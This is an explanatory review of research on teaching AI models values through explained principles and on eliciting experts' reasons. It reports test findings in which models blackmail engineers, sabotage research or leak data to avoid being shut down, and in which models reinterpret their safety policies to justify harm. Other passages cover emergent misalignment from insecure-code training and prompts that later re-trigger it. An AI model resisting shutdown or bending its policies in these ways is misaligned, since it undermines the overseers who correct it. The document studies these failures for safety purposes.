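Citation predictions transferred better. Tong and colleagues trained a version of Scientific Judge only on computer science, and its accuracy in physics rose from 64.4 to 70.9 per cent, though a version trained on all fields reached 81.2. That version also improved, from 76.8 to 88.5 per cent, at predicting which of two papers conference reviewers had scored higher. It kept most of its advantage when both papers were linked to the same researcher, so it was not just recognising the work of famous researchers.

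But papers that reviewers like also tend to attract citations, much as prognosis and wishes were correlated in the doctors' records. A model that had learned only what becomes popular would do well on both tests. To find out whether a model had learned reviewers' judgement or just popularity, researchers would need pairs in which reviewers preferred one paper and later authors mostly cited the other.

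## How the reasons given with the examples change what a model learns

When two considerations always support the same decision in the examples, a developer can look for cases where they conflict or tell the model which one matters. For example, a hospital could train a model on its doctors' decisions and a guide explaining that the ward follows patients' wishes. Experiments published in 2025 and 2026 tested whether such explanations change what a model does in new kinds of cases.

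### Two explanations for the same cheese preferences

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) ran the cleanest of these experiments in *Model Spec Midtraining*. Their examples were chats in which an assistant said which cheeses it preferred, such as cream cheese over Brie. The chats fit a general preference for affordable things and one for American things equally well, and they also fit an assistant that just likes those cheeses.

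The researchers wrote two versions of a *model spec*, a document in which a developer describes how a model should behave. One explained the cheese preferences by affordability and the other by a fondness for American culture. From each version, they generated a varied collection of documents discussing it. They then trained a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model that had not yet learned to hold a conversation, on each collection. Finally, they fine-tuned both copies on the same cheese chats.

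The two copies extended the preferences differently. The copy trained on the affordability documents preferred cheaper items in subjects such as art, transport and fashion. The copy trained on the American documents took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Since the chats were identical, the difference must have come from the documents.

The documents had a weaker effect without the cheese chats. As a control, the researchers trained other copies of the model on the documents and then on general instructions unrelated to cheese. These copies were worse at extending the value to new subjects. So the cheese chats strengthened the value, even though they contained no evidence about which value the researchers had in mind.

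The method does not check whether an explanation is true, and the model followed whichever one the researchers wrote. If a doctor sincerely but wrongly said they based their decisions on prognosis, a model trained this way would probably refuse ventilation to patients the doctor would have ventilated. The method therefore relies heavily on experts explaining their decisions accurately, and whether they can is a separate question.

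### Harmful behaviour by AI agents

Li and colleagues next tried the method on behaviour that developers worry about. In their test, a model works as a company's email agent and discovers from the messages that it may be replaced. It can prevent this by doing harm, such as leaking confidential information or endangering an employee. Researchers call it *agentic misalignment* when a model chooses to do such harm.

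The spec for this experiment explained how fear of being shut down can distort judgement, and why an agent with limited knowledge should distrust the idea that the end justifies the means. It also drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The fine-tuning examples were short conversations in which an assistant answered in line with the spec. They looked nothing like the test, in which the model had to use tools, read a long series of messages and notice the dilemma for itself.

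| | Harmful behaviour, Qwen2.5-32B | Harmful behaviour, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| **Starting rate** | 68% | 54% |
| **Examples with written reasoning** | 48% | 14% |
| **Documents, then examples** | 5% | 7% |

In this experiment, adding documents that explained the principles helped the older model a lot and the newer model less. Documents followed by examples without written reasoning also worked better than examples with reasoning and no documents.

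Li and colleagues calculate that with the documents, Qwen2.5 needed about 40 times fewer examples to reach the same result. Qwen3 needed about 60 times fewer plain examples, or about 10 times fewer examples with reasoning. These figures count only the examples, not the 41 million tokens of training that the documents added.

The advantage also shrank as the number of examples grew. The training sets ranged from 1,250 to 80,000 examples, with one training run at each size. With enough examples that included reasoning, Qwen3 reached almost zero harmful behaviour with or without the documents. Perhaps a large set of examples teaches what the documents teach. But both methods scored almost perfectly on this test, so it can't show whether one would do better on a harder test.

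In the comments on a forum copy of *Model Spec Midtraining*, one of the researchers explains that these models, unlike those in the cheese experiment, had already learned to act as assistants. The team wanted to know whether the method would help models like the ones people use. Another commenter thinks the order of training could matter a lot. A model that already has some concept of itself might learn from the documents only what its developers want to see, and play along for the time being, and it could still do well on the test.

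### Right conduct with and without reasons

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic dealt with the same problem in its own models. In fictional test scenarios, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. The researchers mostly experimented on Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved 22 per cent of the time on average across three tests of whether it would blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

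They first generated scenarios similar to the tests and trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant did nothing wrong in those scenarios. This reduced misconduct only to 15 per cent.

Next, the researchers added an instruction when generating the answers. The most effective one was to think carefully about the role of AI agents, admit uncertainty and oppose deception. They deleted the instruction before training, so the model learned only from the resulting answers. The assistant in these answers was more likely to discuss its ethical obligations instead of simply passing over the chance to misbehave. Training on them reduced misconduct to about 3 per cent. The reasoning was in the visible answers because the researchers had switched off the model's separate private reasoning.

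Their best data was quite unlike the tests because the user, not the assistant, faced the dilemma. In these examples, the user could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and the assistant gave thoughtful advice.

| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Misconduct |
|---|---|
| **No extra training** | 22% |
| **Test-like scenarios, right conduct only (about 30 million tokens)** | 15% |
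| **Test-like scenarios with ethical reasoning (about 30 million tokens)** | about 3% |
| **Test-like scenarios with ethical reasoning (about 85 million tokens)** | about 1% |
| **Advice on users' dilemmas (3 million tokens)** | about 1% |

Training on the advice therefore worked as well as training on about 28 times as much test-like data. The model trained on the advice also did best on a broader automated assessment of misconduct. This is better evidence of generalisation than a low score after training on near-copies of the test. Anthropic had trained an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on test-like scenarios, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations far from those scenarios, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them.

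### Better reasons or just better answers

Kutasov and colleagues summarise part of their work by saying that the reasons matter more than the actions. Their experiments don't fully establish this, because the method that added reasons also improved the answers in other ways.

To produce the advice data, Claude drafted a dilemma, revised it and wrote an answer. It then reviewed the exchange alongside the relevant part of Anthropic's written principles for Claude, and rewrote the answer to fit them as closely as possible. When the researchers skipped revising the dilemma, misconduct was 2 per cent, within the margin of error. When they skipped rewriting the answer, it was 19 per cent, hardly better than with no extra training.

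So advice about dilemmas was not enough by itself, though the unrevised answers presumably gave some reasons too. Rewriting may have produced the improvement by giving better reasons, by making the answers more careful and consistent, or by changing the advice itself.

The comparison between 15 and 3 per cent is more convincing, because the assistant behaved properly in both sets of transcripts. Kutasov and colleagues repeated some of these measurements with exactly 8,000 transcripts in each set and got similar results, so a difference in the number of examples doesn't explain the gap. But the added instruction could still have changed the tone and thoroughness of the answers as well as their reasoning.

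They also ran a separate reinforcement learning experiment that involved no ethical reasons. They took ordinary chat exercises and added descriptions of tools the model didn't need, along with more varied background instructions, but kept the users' requests the same. With these changes, misconduct on the tests fell somewhat faster during training, which suggests that variety in the data helps too.

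### The same insecure code, requested for a class

In 2025 Jan Betley and others fine-tuned GPT-4o to answer programming requests with insecure code, as Dubiński, Betley and colleagues recount in *Conditional misalignment* (2026). The users in the training examples had not asked for security holes, and the assistant didn't mention them. The resulting model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with programming. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*.

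The size of the effect depends on the questions asked. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, notes that the original team counted 20 per cent of answers as misaligned on eight selected questions, but only 6 per cent on 48 questions they had fixed in advance.

The original team also trained two control models, one of them on secure code. The other learned from the same insecure code, but in its examples the users requested the code for a legitimate purpose, such as showing students what to avoid. Neither control became broadly harmful in the original tests. Betley and others suggested that the teaching request gives a reason for the insecure code that doesn't imply the assistant has bad intentions.

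This comparison avoids the problem with Anthropic's rewritten answers because the assistant's answers were the same with and without the teaching request. Their quality therefore can't explain why one model became harmful and the other didn't. The difference must come from the users' messages, which gave a reason for the code.

### When the reason becomes a trigger

*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) turned this effect into a training method. The developer adds an instruction requesting the unwanted behaviour to the training examples, then leaves it out when people use the model. In a simple experiment, every training answer was in Spanish and in capital letters. When the researchers added an instruction to always speak Spanish, the model mostly learned only to write in capitals, and answered later English questions in English.

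When the examples were insecure code, the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced the harm that spread to other subjects. Describing the errors in the code also worked, but a similar-looking instruction with no mention of errors or malice did not. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues think an instruction helps by making the behaviour less surprising. A model told to speak Spanish is already likely to do so, so its general habits don't need to change to match Spanish examples. They regard the teaching request as another form of inoculation.

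Kutasov and colleagues report a similar effect in the opposite direction. When they put an instruction to stop at nothing before well-behaved answers, training on those answers reduced misconduct more. The good conduct was presumably more surprising after such an instruction, so the model had more to learn from it.

The unwanted behaviour can return when a prompt resembles the original instruction. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the insecure code with the teaching requests, then asked it general questions inside a message that said the user was preparing materials for a class. The model gave harmful answers 7.1 per cent of the time, but almost never did so when they asked the same questions without that message. A model trained on secure code gave almost no harmful answers either way. The effect was nearly absent in GPT-4o, at 0.3 per cent.

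So the teaching request did not fully prevent GPT-4.1 from learning the harmful behaviour. It partly tied the behaviour to mentions of classes, including when the subject was unrelated to code.

The wording that brings a behaviour back can be hard to predict. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on another dataset that leads them to answer as Hitler would, and included an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. Most of the models seldom or never claimed to be Hitler without the instruction, but almost always did with it. Some also claimed to be Hitler when instructed never to adopt unexpected characters. The models were evidently responding more to the words the two instructions shared than to what the instructions meant.

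*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) offers a partial explanation. It compares models' *activations*, the numbers a network calculates internally as it processes text. Prompts that bring back more of the behaviour produce activations closer to those from the training instruction. Comparing activations predicts a prompt's effect better than comparing the texts alone. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tried an invented word in place of ordinary instructions, but every cue it tested still increased harmful behaviour.

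Written reasoning in the training examples can reduce the problem. Dubiński and colleagues trained DeepSeek-V3.1 on deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions, with an instruction that explained the wrong answers as a kind of game. When they later repeated the instruction, the model gave harmful answers to unrelated questions 18.4 per cent of the time. They then used answers from a model that had written out its reasoning first, often including that the user wanted a wrong answer. Training on both the reasoning and the answers lowered the rate to 3.1 per cent.

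But keeping only the answers and deleting the reasoning still lowered the rate to 6.3 per cent. Most of the improvement therefore came from something other than the text of the reasons, perhaps the format of the examples or differences in the answers themselves.

A hospital could have the same problem. If every record of a declined ventilator contained the note "patient refused", a model might learn to decline whenever those words appear, even in the note "nobody knows whether the patient refused". The developer would need to test the model on notes with different wording and on notes that mean the opposite.

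### Uneven replications

The result of the teaching control is less certain than it first seemed, partly because insecure code doesn't make every model harmful. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and then tested 12 open models from four families. Only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became more harmful in both training runs, and three others did so in one of the two runs.

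The harm also appeared late in training. On average, the affected models had learned 93 per cent of the coding task by the last checkpoint before the harm appeared, so developers could often avoid it by stopping early. Schreiber and Goldstein compared insecure code with secure code but did not include the teaching version, so their results narrow the range of cases where a reason could prevent harm but can't show whether it does.

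Nadaf tested the teaching version on the 14-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-14B, and it did not reduce harmful answers. Between 1.8 and 5.2 per cent of answers were harmful after training on unexplained insecure code, and between 4.5 and 8.0 per cent after training on the same code with teaching requests. The first training step pushed the model slightly harder towards harmful answers when the code had no explanation, but the difference was only about 7 per cent of the push that both versions shared, and it had no visible effect on the answers by the end of training.

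Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, presented the same bad content either as advice or as computer code, and the code format produced 52.5 per cent less misalignment on average. A teaching request also changes how the users' messages look, so some of its effect might come from their appearance rather than from the reason given. The similar-looking instruction failed in Tan, Woodruff and colleagues' experiment, which is evidence against this explanation for GPT-4.1, but nobody has ruled it out in general.

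### Explanations against more detailed rules

Some developers try to give models values and good judgement, while others rely more on clear rules. Supporters of explanations usually argue that a model that knows why a rule exists can work out what to do in cases the rule doesn't cover. Opponents argue that values are vague and more detailed rules leave less room for error.

Li and colleagues compared the two approaches using three specs with the same five core rules. One contained only the rules, another explained the values behind each rule, and the last divided each rule into many subrules. The last two specs were the same length. They used the same amount of training data for each spec.

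Both additions reduced harmful behaviour, so the experiment doesn't show that reasons are better than rules in general. Explanations were more effective against what the researchers call policy misuse, where a model reinterprets its own safety policies to justify a harmful action. Models trained on the bare rules sometimes did this.

| Policy misuse after training on | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
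| **Rules only** | 20% | 6% |
| **Rules with subrules** | 12% | 2% |
| **Rules with explanations** | 2% | 0% |

An explanation makes it harder to read a rule in a way that defeats its purpose. Suppose a hospital rule tells doctors to avoid burdensome treatment. A model could cite it to refuse ventilation to a patient who wants it despite the burden. That refusal would be harder to justify if the rule came with an explanation that it exists to protect patients from treatment they don't want. A subrule for patients who accept the burden would also work, but someone would have to think of that case beforehand.

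Kutasov and colleagues also conclude that teaching principles can work better than teaching by example alone, and that doing both works best. They mainly compared principles with examples of good behaviour, so their results don't show whether an explanation works better than a more detailed rule.

### Whether the lesson lasts

Developers usually train a model further after teaching it principles, and this can undo what it learned. Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Helpfulness Hurts*, started with a copy of Llama 3.1 8B that had learned compassion for animals from 3,000 synthetic texts. Its score on 30 English questions about the treatment of animals fell from 60.2 per cent to 35.7 per cent after further training on general helpfulness. When the further training was on programming instead, the score was 65.2 per cent, which is not significantly different from the starting score.

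Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefit of training on documents about Anthropic's principles survived later reinforcement learning. However, that reinforcement learning was meant to make the model harmless, so it pushed the model in the same direction as the documents, whereas Seawell and colleagues' helpfulness examples did not. A hospital that taught a model its principles and then trained it to please patients would need to check afterwards whether the model still followed them.

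### Why reasons might help

These results have at least three possible explanations. Reasons may select among ideas the model already has, they may give it new information, or they may simply come with better training data. Which explanation is right matters for tacit knowledge. If reasons only have to select among existing ideas, a doctor might need only to hint at a consideration that the model already represents. If the model needs new information, the doctor has to put it into words, which may be impossible.

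A small calculation shows how selection could produce the cheese results. Suppose a learner starts with a 90 per cent chance that the assistant in the chats chooses cheeses at random, a 5 per cent chance that it prefers affordable things and a 5 per cent chance that it prefers American things. If the documents multiply the odds that it prefers affordable things by nine, the probability of that preference rises from 5 to 32 per cent.

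The learner then sees ten cheese preferences that both values predict with certainty, while each preference would have a 50 per cent chance under random choice. This almost rules out random choice, and the probability of affordability rises to 90 per cent. Without the documents, the same preferences would leave the two values at about 50 per cent each. Neural networks don't calculate like this, but the calculation shows how examples that can't distinguish two values can still make a learner more confident in the one that the documents support.

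Experiments on models trained to be harmful also suggest that training draws on something already present in the model. Before any harmful training, Nadaf identified a small set of directions along which Qwen2.5-14B's activations differed when the same text was attributed to a reckless speaker rather than a careful one. Training the model on bad advice then made 27.7 per cent of its answers harmful. Blocking those directions throughout training reduced this to zero, but blocking randomly chosen directions left it at 27.5 per cent. Adding the directions to the model's activations without training it on bad advice made as many as 45.4 per cent of its answers harmful. However, blocking the directions also stopped the model from learning the bad advice, so it may have lost the ability to play any bad character.

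Li, Dai and colleagues dispute the idea that such a model adopts an evil persona. They found that a question drew more harmful answers the closer it was to the harmful training examples in the original model's activations, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm. Models they instructed to play an evil character did not show this pattern. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also used a model's activations before training to partly predict which questions it would answer badly afterwards. Researchers disagree about whether training selects a whole character, but the model's state before training clearly affects how far a lesson spreads.

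The same seems to be true of good values. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained models on 49 values, one at a time, and measured how each affected the model's behaviour on 66 values. The similarity between two values' written descriptions hardly predicted whether training on one would affect the other, with a correlation of 0.05. The similarity between the model's activations when applying the values was a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.45, where the highest possible score was about 0.89. A developer who explains a value therefore can't tell from the words alone which other values the training will affect.

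Kutasov and colleagues favour a related explanation for Claude 4's misconduct. They think a model falls back on what it learned from general text, including science fiction about dangerous AI, when its safety training doesn't cover a situation. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Training on stories about well-behaved AIs and documents about Anthropic's principles lowered the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, though the stories were not specifically about blackmail. The stories described the characters' reasons, but the researchers are unsure whether the reasons were necessary or whether any stories about kind and ethical AIs would have worked.

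Other findings fit better with the idea that reasons add information. Models that could recall more facts about Anthropic's principles also tended to blackmail less. The subrules in Li and colleagues' experiment helped too, most obviously by specifying what the model should do in more cases.

Selection and information may also work one after the other. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues first taught a small model that someone called Bob speaks Spanish. They then trained it on Spanish answers in capitals with the instruction "You are Bob". This instruction reduced how much the model learned to answer in Spanish, about as well as a direct instruction to speak Spanish did. The name could have this effect only because the model had already learned about Bob. A similar test, in which the model was taught that Alice writes in capitals, worked less well.

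An experiment on the doctors' records could separate the three explanations. The developer would train four models on the same decisions. The first would get no commentary, the second explanations based on prognosis, the third explanations based on consent, and the fourth equally long and careful notes on the history of ventilators. The developer would then test all four on cases where the patient is unlikely to survive but wants ventilation, and on cases where the patient is likely to survive but refuses it.

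If the history notes changed these decisions as much as the explanations did, the effect would come from the extra text, not the reasons. If the prognosis and consent models made opposite decisions, as the two cheese models' preferences suggest they would, that would mean the content of the reasons matters.

To find out whether reasons teach the model something new or only help it choose among ideas it already has, the developer could repeat the test with a made-up consideration, such as a patient's score on a fictional scale. If reasons only help the model choose, a brief mention of the scale should have little effect. If they add information, documents that explain the scale should make the model apply it to new patients, and more thorough documents should work better.

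## Asking experts for their reasons

A model trained on explanations tends to follow the explanation it gets, whether or not it is true. A hospital that wants a model to decide for the same reasons as its doctors therefore has to find out what those reasons are. It can ask the doctors, but if a judgement is tacit, a doctor may leave out the cue that mattered or sincerely give a reason that played no part in the decision.

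### Explaining a choice afterwards

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, gathered evidence that people often misreport what influenced them. In one study, 52 passers-by judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when interviewers asked directly whether it had mattered, almost everyone denied it.

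In another study, 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean" and "moon", then had to name a detergent. Across eight such tests, the word pairs raised the share of students who gave the expected answer (Tide, for the detergent question) from 10 to 20 per cent. Nearly all of them remembered the pairs, but they said they chose Tide because it was the best-known brand or because their mother used it.

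Nisbett and Wilson argue that people infer a plausible cause for their response and report that, rather than observing the actual cause. They had 152 students read a passage from a novel in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. Some versions left out a description of the baby's messy crib, and this omission made no detectable difference to the passage's emotional impact. But 86 per cent of the students who had read the description said it had increased the impact, and students who had not read it predicted much the same effect. Both groups were apparently relying on the same common-sense theory about what moves readers.

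Experts can easily give plausible explanations for their decisions. A doctor who declines to ventilate a patient can always cite the prognosis, because medical training treats it as a good reason. The explanation would sound the same whether the prognosis or the patient's resigned manner had led to the decision. Nisbett and Wilson expected people to report causes accurately when the causes are both noticeable and plausible, but tacit cues are often neither.

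They acknowledged weaknesses in their studies. They had deliberately looked for situations in which people would be wrong. Position may only have tipped the balance between the stockings, so shoppers could have been right that something else mattered more. Some may also have denied the effect to avoid looking silly. Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, went further, calling the review of earlier research selective and arguing that people's ideas about what the experimenters expected could account for the results.

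A philosophical critique, *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), argues that sceptics about introspection confuse the causes of a decision with the process of deciding, and introspection with reasoning about the decision afterwards. A shopper might accurately describe comparing the fabrics without knowing why the last pair seemed best. This is a reasonable defence of introspection, but it doesn't help developers much, because they need to know what caused the choice.

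### Reasons for choices people never made

The stockings study shows that people as a group misreport their reasons, but it can't show which individuals were wrong. Johansson, Hall and colleagues found a way to do that in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005). They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. In three of the 15 pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

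People noticed only 46 of the 354 swaps at the time, or 13 per cent. Even when they had unlimited time and the faces looked quite different, they noticed no more than 27 per cent. The researchers call this *choice blindness*. People justified the swapped faces with as much confidence, detail and emotion as the faces they had really chosen. Some cited features that only the swapped face had, which could not have been the reason for their original choice. Others described the original face, for example by praising the smile of a woman who looked solemn in the photograph they were holding.

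Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) point out in *Restoring sight in choice blindness* that people can notice a change without objecting to it. They had 41 people choose between photographs on a computer and swapped eight choices per person. People reported 56 per cent of the swaps at the time, but correctly identified 84 per cent afterwards, when the researchers explained the trick and asked which pairs had been swapped. Their pupils also widened at swapped pictures, including ones they had not reported.

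Swaps were easier to notice in this experiment than in the card trick, because there were more of them and people looked at each picture for five seconds before explaining. The experiment still suggests that many earlier participants knew more about their choices than they said. But the reasons people give can still be unreliable. Ten people reported no swaps during the experiment, and nine of them said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of it. Eight of the ten said they had given reasons for the picture in front of them. They knew what they had chosen but made up an explanation because someone had asked for one.

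Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, ran a similar test on the kind of comparisons used to train reward models. Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs of AI answers. Four times per worker, the next page presented the answer they had rejected as their choice and asked them to justify it. The workers objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps.

| What the justification referred to | Share of the 200 swaps |
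|---|---|
| **The swap itself** | 9.0% |
| **The answer the worker had really chosen** | 34.5% |
| **The swapped answer** | 21.0% |
| **Nothing specific to either answer** | 35.5% |

One worker chose an answer explaining how Lucifer came to be called the morning star. The worker was then shown the other answer, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, and praised it as "specific and accurate".

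The table is less damning than the headline figure of 91 per cent unreported. When workers gave a specific reason without objecting, it matched their real choice more often than the swapped one. The third of justifications that were vague, such as "Good response. I like it", may be a larger problem for a developer, because they would be useless even if sincere. Wu's page also showed only one answer, while professional labelling tools often keep both in view. Language models classified the justifications, though Wu reports checking them by hand. The workers were not specialists, and a doctor might remember a decision about a patient much better than a worker remembers a preference between two unfamiliar texts. As Ghafouri and colleagues note, people sometimes answer such questions without holding any opinion, in which case they have no reason to give.

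### What people can report accurately

People explain their choices much better when the considerations are in front of them. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025), people made 100 choices between pairs of homes to rent or films to watch. Each option had nine listed attributes, such as a home's size or the traffic nearby. Afterwards, people said how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers compared these weights with the ones that best explained their choices.

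For each person, the researchers calculated the correlation between the two sets of weights. It averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of films. Many of the renters had used just one attribute, which is easy to report, but without them the averages for homes were still 0.75 and 0.82. Morris and colleagues also asked 147 decision scientists to predict the result for homes, and their average guess was 0.44.

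People might have worked out their weights by looking back at what they chose, as an outsider could. To test this, the researchers showed each person's choices to an observer and paid the observer for accuracy. The observers' correlations were lower than the choosers' by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films, so the choosers probably knew something that their choices didn't reveal.

They were less accurate in reporting how they had combined the attributes, for example whether they had ignored all but the most important one. Between 35 and 47 per cent described their method entirely correctly, compared with the 17 per cent expected by chance.

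These results are compatible with the stockings study. Morris and colleagues listed every attribute and told people in advance to notice how they chose, whereas the shoppers had no reason to think of position as a factor. A doctor may therefore be able to say quite accurately how much weight they give to prognosis and a patient's wishes, without being aware that they also respond to the patient's manner.

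A hospital could check the stated weights in the same way, but the doctor would have to judge new cases in which prognosis and wishes vary separately.

### Interviewing for tacit knowledge

The builders of early expert systems learned that asking specialists direct questions can produce little. Edward Feigenbaum, a founder of the field, described getting knowledge out of specialists as the field's bottleneck. Specialists tended to state textbook rules and then disagree with the program that followed those rules, so the programmers showed them the program's mistakes and added more rules.

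Even a correct rule could omit the reason for it. MYCIN, a Stanford program from the 1970s that recommended antibiotics, had a rule against giving tetracycline to children under eight. William Clancey, who worked on the program, pointed out in 1983 that the rule did not include its justification, which is that the drug stains growing teeth. A doctor who knows this can decide to accept stained teeth if no other drug will save the child, but MYCIN had no basis for making that exception.

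The psychologist Gary Klein and others developed a more careful kind of interview, the *critical decision method*, while studying people such as fire commanders. It goes over a single real incident several times:

1. The expert picks a difficult incident in which their own judgement affected the outcome, and tells the story without interruption.
2. The interviewer and the expert build a timeline and mark the points at which the expert could have acted differently.
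3. At each of these points, the interviewer asks what the expert saw and heard, what they were trying to achieve, what they expected to happen and which other options they considered.
4. The interviewer asks what the expert would have done if some detail had been different, and what a less experienced person might have missed.

In *Sources of Power* (1998), Klein describes a lieutenant whose crew was spraying water on a kitchen fire. The lieutenant suddenly ordered everyone out, and soon afterwards the floor they had been standing on collapsed. The lieutenant at first credited a sixth sense, but under detailed questioning said that the fire had not responded to the water as expected and that the room was too hot for such a quiet fire. The main fire was in the basement, and the floor muffled its noise.

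Asking an expert only "why?" invites a theory, and the lieutenant's theory was that he had a sixth sense. When asked what he had seen, heard and expected, he described cues that someone else could learn to look for. Interviews with nurses who cared for premature babies similarly revealed signs of infection that were missing from the training literature. A developer also needs the questions in the fourth step to fill the empty cells of the doctors' table.

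The method still depends on memory. By the time of the interview, the lieutenant knew about the basement, and could have picked out the heat and the quiet because they fitted that explanation. Nisbett and Wilson's objection applies as much to a careful account as to a hasty one. Interviews are more useful for finding possible reasons than for confirming them. To check whether the quiet mattered, a researcher could test commanders on simulated fires that differ only in how loud they are.

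### Turning reasons into training data

The simplest way to use reasons in training is to attach a short *rationale* to each comparison, so the reward model learns from "B, because A ignores the patient's refusal" instead of just "B". Zachary Ankner and others (2024) trained reward models to write a critique of an answer before scoring it. This raised their accuracy at picking the better answer on a standard test by about 5 percentage points for a small model and 6 for a large one.

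However, another language model wrote the critiques used in training, so the result shows that written reasons can help a reward model, but not that experts' own reasons would. Replacing the expert's account with a model's also brings new problems. When Wu told 15 language models that they had preferred the answer they had actually rejected, most objected, but some did so only because their earlier reasoning was still in the conversation. With that reasoning removed, the rate at which DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false choice rose from 1.5 to 51.7 per cent.

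When experts explain a choice afterwards, they may make up reasons to fit it. Wu suggests having people state their criteria before they choose. Arzberger and colleagues propose recording the judge's values and circumstances along with each judgement. They warn that a simple ranking of abstract values will miss much of what people mean by them. They also warn that people often need guided reflection or discussion to become aware of their values in a particular situation.

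A *rubric* lists the reasons in advance as criteria. For HealthBench, OpenAI's 2025 test of medical advice, 262 doctors wrote more than 48,000 criteria for 5,000 conversations. Each criterion adds or subtracts up to 10 points, and a language model checks which ones an answer meets.

OpenAI compared GPT-4.1's grading decisions with doctors' decisions on criteria that several doctors had agreed were important. GPT-4.1 scored 0.71 on a measure of agreement that runs from 0 to 1. In five of the seven subject areas, it agreed with the doctors more closely than the average doctor did. So a model can apply these criteria about as consistently as doctors can, but doctors sometimes disagreed about whether an answer met a criterion even when they agreed that the criterion mattered.

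Developers have since used rubrics as rewards in training. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Anisha Gunjal and others (2025) report that models trained this way scored up to about 30 per cent higher on HealthBench, in relative terms, than models trained on a single overall rating from a language model. Part of this gain may come from training on the same kind of checklist that the test uses. Language models wrote the training rubrics, often with the help of a good reference answer, so experts contributed indirectly.

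Rubrics usually add up points, but experts don't always judge that way. Suppose a rubric subtracts 10 points for ignoring a patient's refusal and adds 3 points for each of five lesser merits, such as clear language. An answer that ignores the refusal but has all five merits scores 5, while an answer that respects the refusal but has only one merit scores 3. The first answer wins, though perhaps no doctor wanted it to. Rubric writers can add a criterion for each such case they foresee, but they can't add criteria for cues they can't name.

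Written principles are more general. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution that it uses to train its Claude models. The document mostly explains why Claude should behave in certain ways, but it keeps firm rules for some high-stakes cases and states which aims should generally come first when they conflict. In earlier experiments, training on documents about Anthropic's principles, together with stories about well-behaved AIs, substantially reduced blackmail in tests.

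These are the developer's reasons, though, and they don't show how any expert judges. A model can be given the principle that it should respect a patient's wishes, but that doesn't settle whether a frightened patient's "no" is a considered refusal. Arzberger and colleagues argue that a value takes on concrete meaning only in a particular situation, so nobody can fully define it beforehand. The investors who wrote instructions for Bridgewater's models met a similar limit, as labelled examples still improved accuracy after the instructions stopped helping.

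### Reconstructing reasons from actions

If experts can't supply their reasons, a model can try to reconstruct them. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *LeAct*, do this for experts that never explain themselves, such as programs that solve poker games. Their method trains a small language model, the student, in repeated rounds:

1. The student reads a situation and a rough description of the expert's action, such as "mostly fold with occasional calls". It writes eight explanations of why this is the best strategy.
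2. The method scores each explanation by how much it helps the student predict the expert's action.
3. It keeps the best two explanations, provided that they help at all.
4. The student trains on these, learning to write the explanation and then the expert's action from the situation alone.

The score in the second step is

gain = log *p*(action | situation, explanation) − log *p*(action | situation)

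If the student gives the expert's action a 40 per cent chance unaided and an 80 per cent chance after reading an explanation, the gain is log 2, or about 0.69.

Yang and colleagues compared LeAct with plain imitation, which uses no explanations, and with *expert iteration*. In expert iteration, the student reasons without access to the expert's action, and the method keeps the reasoning that leads to the action closest to the expert's. The table shows results for situations that were not in the training data.

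| | Plain imitation | Expert iteration | LeAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Small poker game with new card ranks (distance from expert, lower is better)** | 2.110 | 2.071 | 0.716 |
| **Larger poker game (distance from expert, lower is better)** | 0.0145 | 0.0053 | 0.0019 |
| **New block-stacking tasks (share of blocks placed correctly)** | 39.8% | 43.6% | 57.8% |

In the small poker game, the student played worse when the researchers kept explanations at random instead of selecting them. The researchers also checked whether explanations scored well just by quoting the solver's exact probabilities. Explanations that quoted these probabilities had a lower average gain than those that didn't.

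The advantage has limits. In the smallest poker game, plain imitation was enough, because the student could memorise the right play for every situation. LeAct's play was still much further from the solver's on new card ranks than on familiar ones. The first explanations came from a stronger language model, so the students did not learn to explain poker entirely on their own. In the block-stacking tasks, the "experts" were also language models, and the method used a simpler score based on whether the student's action matched theirs.

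No human expert took part. A poker solver is nearly optimal, can be consulted indefinitely and gives its strategy for any situation, and the rules of poker define what winning means. More importantly, the solver calculates its strategy numerically and has no reasons in words, so the explanations that helped the student play well can't have been the solver's own.

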